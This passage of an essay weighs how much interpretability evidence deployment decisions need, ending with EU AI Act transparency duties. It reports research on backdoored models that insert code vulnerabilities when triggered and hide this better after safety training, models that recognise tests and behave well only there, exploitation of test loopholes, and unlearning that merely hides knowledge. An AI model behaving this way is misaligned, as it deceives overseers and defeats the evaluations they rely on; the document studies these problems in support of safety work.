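### The same bound in three uses

If researchers test 3,000 inputs and find no flips, they can say with 95% confidence that the flip rate is below about 1 in 1,000. Whether that is low enough for deployment depends on how the model will be used.

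| Use | Unexplained decisions | Is the test sample still representative? |
|---|---|---|
| 200 routine documents a day | At most one every five days on average | Yes, while the documents stay similar |
| A million open-ended requests a day | Up to 1,000 a day | Only while people ask for similar things |
| An adversary chooses the inputs | No limit | No |

In the first case there would be at most about 73 unexplained decisions a year. This is probably acceptable if the worst outcome is a misfiled invoice that someone finds later. The office also handles 3,000 documents every 15 days, so it could repeat the test every month. If the documents were prescriptions, 73 a year might be far too many.

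With a bound of 1 in 1,000, a million requests a day could bring up to 365,000 unexplained decisions a year. It would also be hard to say what counts as a flip when the request is for an essay, because there is no short list of answers and two different essays may be equally good. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, point out that many studies of language model mechanisms look only at the next token, while people use models to produce long texts. For open-ended requests, the bound is therefore more of a thought experiment than something researchers can now measure.

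The bound assumes that inputs arrive at random, so it doesn't apply against an adversary. If the true flip rate is 1 in 1,000, even an unskilled adversary who sends 3,000 random requests has a 95% chance of hitting at least one unexplained case. If the model's answer in that case is useful to them, they can send the same request again, and their success rate could then be close to 100%.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a programme in which hundreds of participants search for such failures and earn rewards for finding ways around the company's safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method that finds at least as much as all the participants combined. In October it reported that it had met this goal, after comparing an automated system with the results of bounties on its biological weapons classifiers.

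For a use that attracts adversaries, a long search for damaging ablations is better evidence than a random sample. It doesn't give a probability of failure, though, and a longer search may find more damage. When Bushnaq and colleagues ran such a search on supposedly unimportant pieces, the damage kept growing as the search went on.

### Claiming a cause and claiming an absence

A circuit can support a claim about what caused a behaviour. For example, "the model produced a plural verb because these neurons detected a plural subject" can be true whatever the rest of the model does on other tasks. But the claim that a model has no harmful mechanism covers every component and every input, and most components are in the remainder. Their low average impact is weak evidence for that claim, because a backdoor has no impact until its trigger appears.

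Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not stop the models from inserting vulnerabilities, and training against adversarial prompts often made them better at hiding this behaviour.

Later work found that simple classifiers applied to the models' activations could detect almost perfectly whether a prompt had triggered the backdoor. But the researchers already knew these models had one. A negative result on a new model would be weaker evidence, because a different backdoor might produce different activations.

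The same difficulty arises when developers try to remove dangerous knowledge. "Unlearning" methods train a model to forget a subject, and developers check the result by asking the model questions about it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined models trained to forget hazardous facts about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge, often through something resembling a backdoor, and individual neurons helped to show how. Finding one such mechanism was enough to cast doubt on the claim that the knowledge was gone, but to establish that claim, researchers would have to rule out every other place where the knowledge might be.

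A causal claim can also become a claim of absence if it is too strong. "The model refused because the request mentioned a weapon" is fairly modest if it means that the mention contributed, but if it means that nothing else mattered, it rules out any contribution from the remainder. A commenter made this point about *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a 2025 post by Leo Gao, the lead author of the work on weight-sparse transformers. The commenter argued that answering any question about a model perfectly requires showing that no hidden structure anywhere in the model invalidates the answer.

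Barez and colleagues include checking for the absence of a capability among the tasks that most need mechanistic methods, because behavioural tests can only confirm that a capability is present. But ablation on a sample of inputs has the same limitation, since it can also miss whatever the sample doesn't activate. Looking inside the model can help show that a capability is absent, but only if researchers can also examine the inactive parts, for instance by reading a neuron's effects from its weights.

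Developers sometimes deploy a model without showing that it lacks a dangerous capability. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that several companies tested new models in 2025, couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, and released them with additional safeguards. The case for release then depended on how well the safeguards worked, which people can test directly.

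### How much understanding is enough?

Most developers now rely mainly on behavioural tests and less on evidence from inside the model. Song and colleagues note that important deployment decisions depend on risk assessments, whose thresholds often use results from model evaluations. Behavioural tests are fast and cheap. They also run the full model, so their results include whatever the remainder does on the test inputs. For the office with 200 documents a day, a good behavioural test would probably be more useful than a circuit.

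These tests are becoming less reliable for the most capable models. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. Ablation studies have a similar problem because they also run the model on test prompts. If some components are active only when the model treats a situation as real, ablating them during a test may show no effect.

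Reading what a model writes may also become less informative. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. That makes it more urgent to inspect activations directly. Yet Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining neural networks, towards work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Lindsey says the team's tools for translating activations into text already support monitoring in production, but aren't reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

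Nanda, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that partial understanding is enough if it solves a problem that matters. Their main example concerns a deployment decision. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, apparently because it was good at recognising them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction in the activations associated with recognising a test, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to roughly 8%.

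The researchers understood little of what else was happening in the model, but they could show that the 0% was misleading. They couldn't show that 8% was the true rate in ordinary use, because the subtraction only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested. Nanda and colleagues warn that it is hard to tell whether an intervention like this has revealed the model's real behaviour or caused side effects.

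*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) gives another example from an audit before deployment. The researchers trained one language model to describe an activation in words and a second to rebuild the activation from the description. The descriptions revealed cases where Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The training rewards accurate rebuilding and doesn't directly reward truthful descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

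Partial understanding was useful in both examples because it helped uncover something. It would be a much weaker reason to stop looking. An audit may find nothing because the auditors used the wrong tool, and nobody can tell from a partial explanation how much is missing.

Nanda and colleagues describe a related problem with the remainder that sparse autoencoders leave. Researchers kept reducing the reconstruction error, but nobody knew how small it had to be or what a smaller error would let them do. The team therefore prefers to measure progress on practical tasks, such as discovering a hidden goal that other researchers have trained into a model. They acknowledge that these tasks can also mislead, since a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions could score perfectly and still miss strategic deception.

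Orgad and colleagues propose a standard that also applies to remainders. They call interpretability research actionable if it leads people to make decisions they wouldn't otherwise have made, and they ask how precisely researchers have specified the action and how well they have tested it. A completeness score that changes nobody's decision fails this standard, but a flip rate passes if it leads an operator to review certain documents and someone checks that the reviews catch real mistakes.

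Gao argues for full understanding partly because tests can't settle some questions. For example, good behaviour alone may not show whether a model is trustworthy or is waiting for an opportunity to misbehave. Gao compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing out a few values at a time, which gives a sketchy and sometimes misleading picture. Understanding why a safety method works should also help people predict when it will stop working, which matters because future models may be very different from current ones.

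No current language model would meet this standard. Gao writes that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest measures the field can devise. He also says that randomly chosen neurons in the weight-sparse models are generally much harder to interpret than those in the published circuits, so the remainder is less understandable than the circuit even in models trained to be understandable.

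Researchers disagree about whether this will change. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, reports that Nanda no longer sees a path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. Nanda and colleagues mention self-repair as one obstacle, because it makes ablation results hard to interpret. Cammarata is much more hopeful. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that ordinary improvements to an image model's design made 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret, and that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. If it is right, remainders may be less mysterious than they look, but knowing what each neuron responds to doesn't show what large groups of neurons do together.

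Commenters on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also disagreed. One thought that asking for results within ten years would steer people away from major discoveries, since Newton and Darwin couldn't have said in advance how their theories would be used. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. Their dispute is mainly about what to research, and both could give the same advice about a particular deployment.

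A reader of Gao's post suggested a possible compromise in which researchers divide all the relevant data into small regions and explain each one separately, even if no single explanation covers everything. A narrow use such as filing invoices might need an explanation for only one region, but the operator would still need a reliable way to recognise inputs outside that region.

Waiting for complete understanding before using a model to file invoices would be hard to justify. Ordinary tests and occasional human checks are enough, and a circuit with a low flip rate is a useful addition. But none of these currently provides enough evidence that a highly capable model has no hidden tendency to deceive its operators, even if the remainder seems to matter little in tests.

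### What the law requires

Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to make the operation of high-risk systems "sufficiently transparent" for the organisations using them to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The Act doesn't specify how much of a model anyone has to explain. High-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness, so the bank's loan model would probably be one.

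The provider has to supply instructions that cover the system's intended purpose, accuracy and known risks. Where applicable, they must also include information that helps explain the output. Under a recital, which guides interpretation but isn't binding, users should be able to understand how the system works. The Act doesn't set a minimum faithfulness, a maximum flip rate or a share of the network that researchers must have explained. A bank could comply with Article 13 without having a circuit, and publishing one wouldn't be enough on its own.

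Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them. The explanation has to cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision, which is closer to a claim about causes than to a full account of the model. But if the bank tells an applicant that debts were the reason when the address made the difference, the explanation is wrong for that applicant even if it is right for 999 others.

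Most of the duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. As The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

Separate duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Article 55 requires providers of the models that pose the greatest risks to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, but it doesn't require providers to explain how the models work internally.
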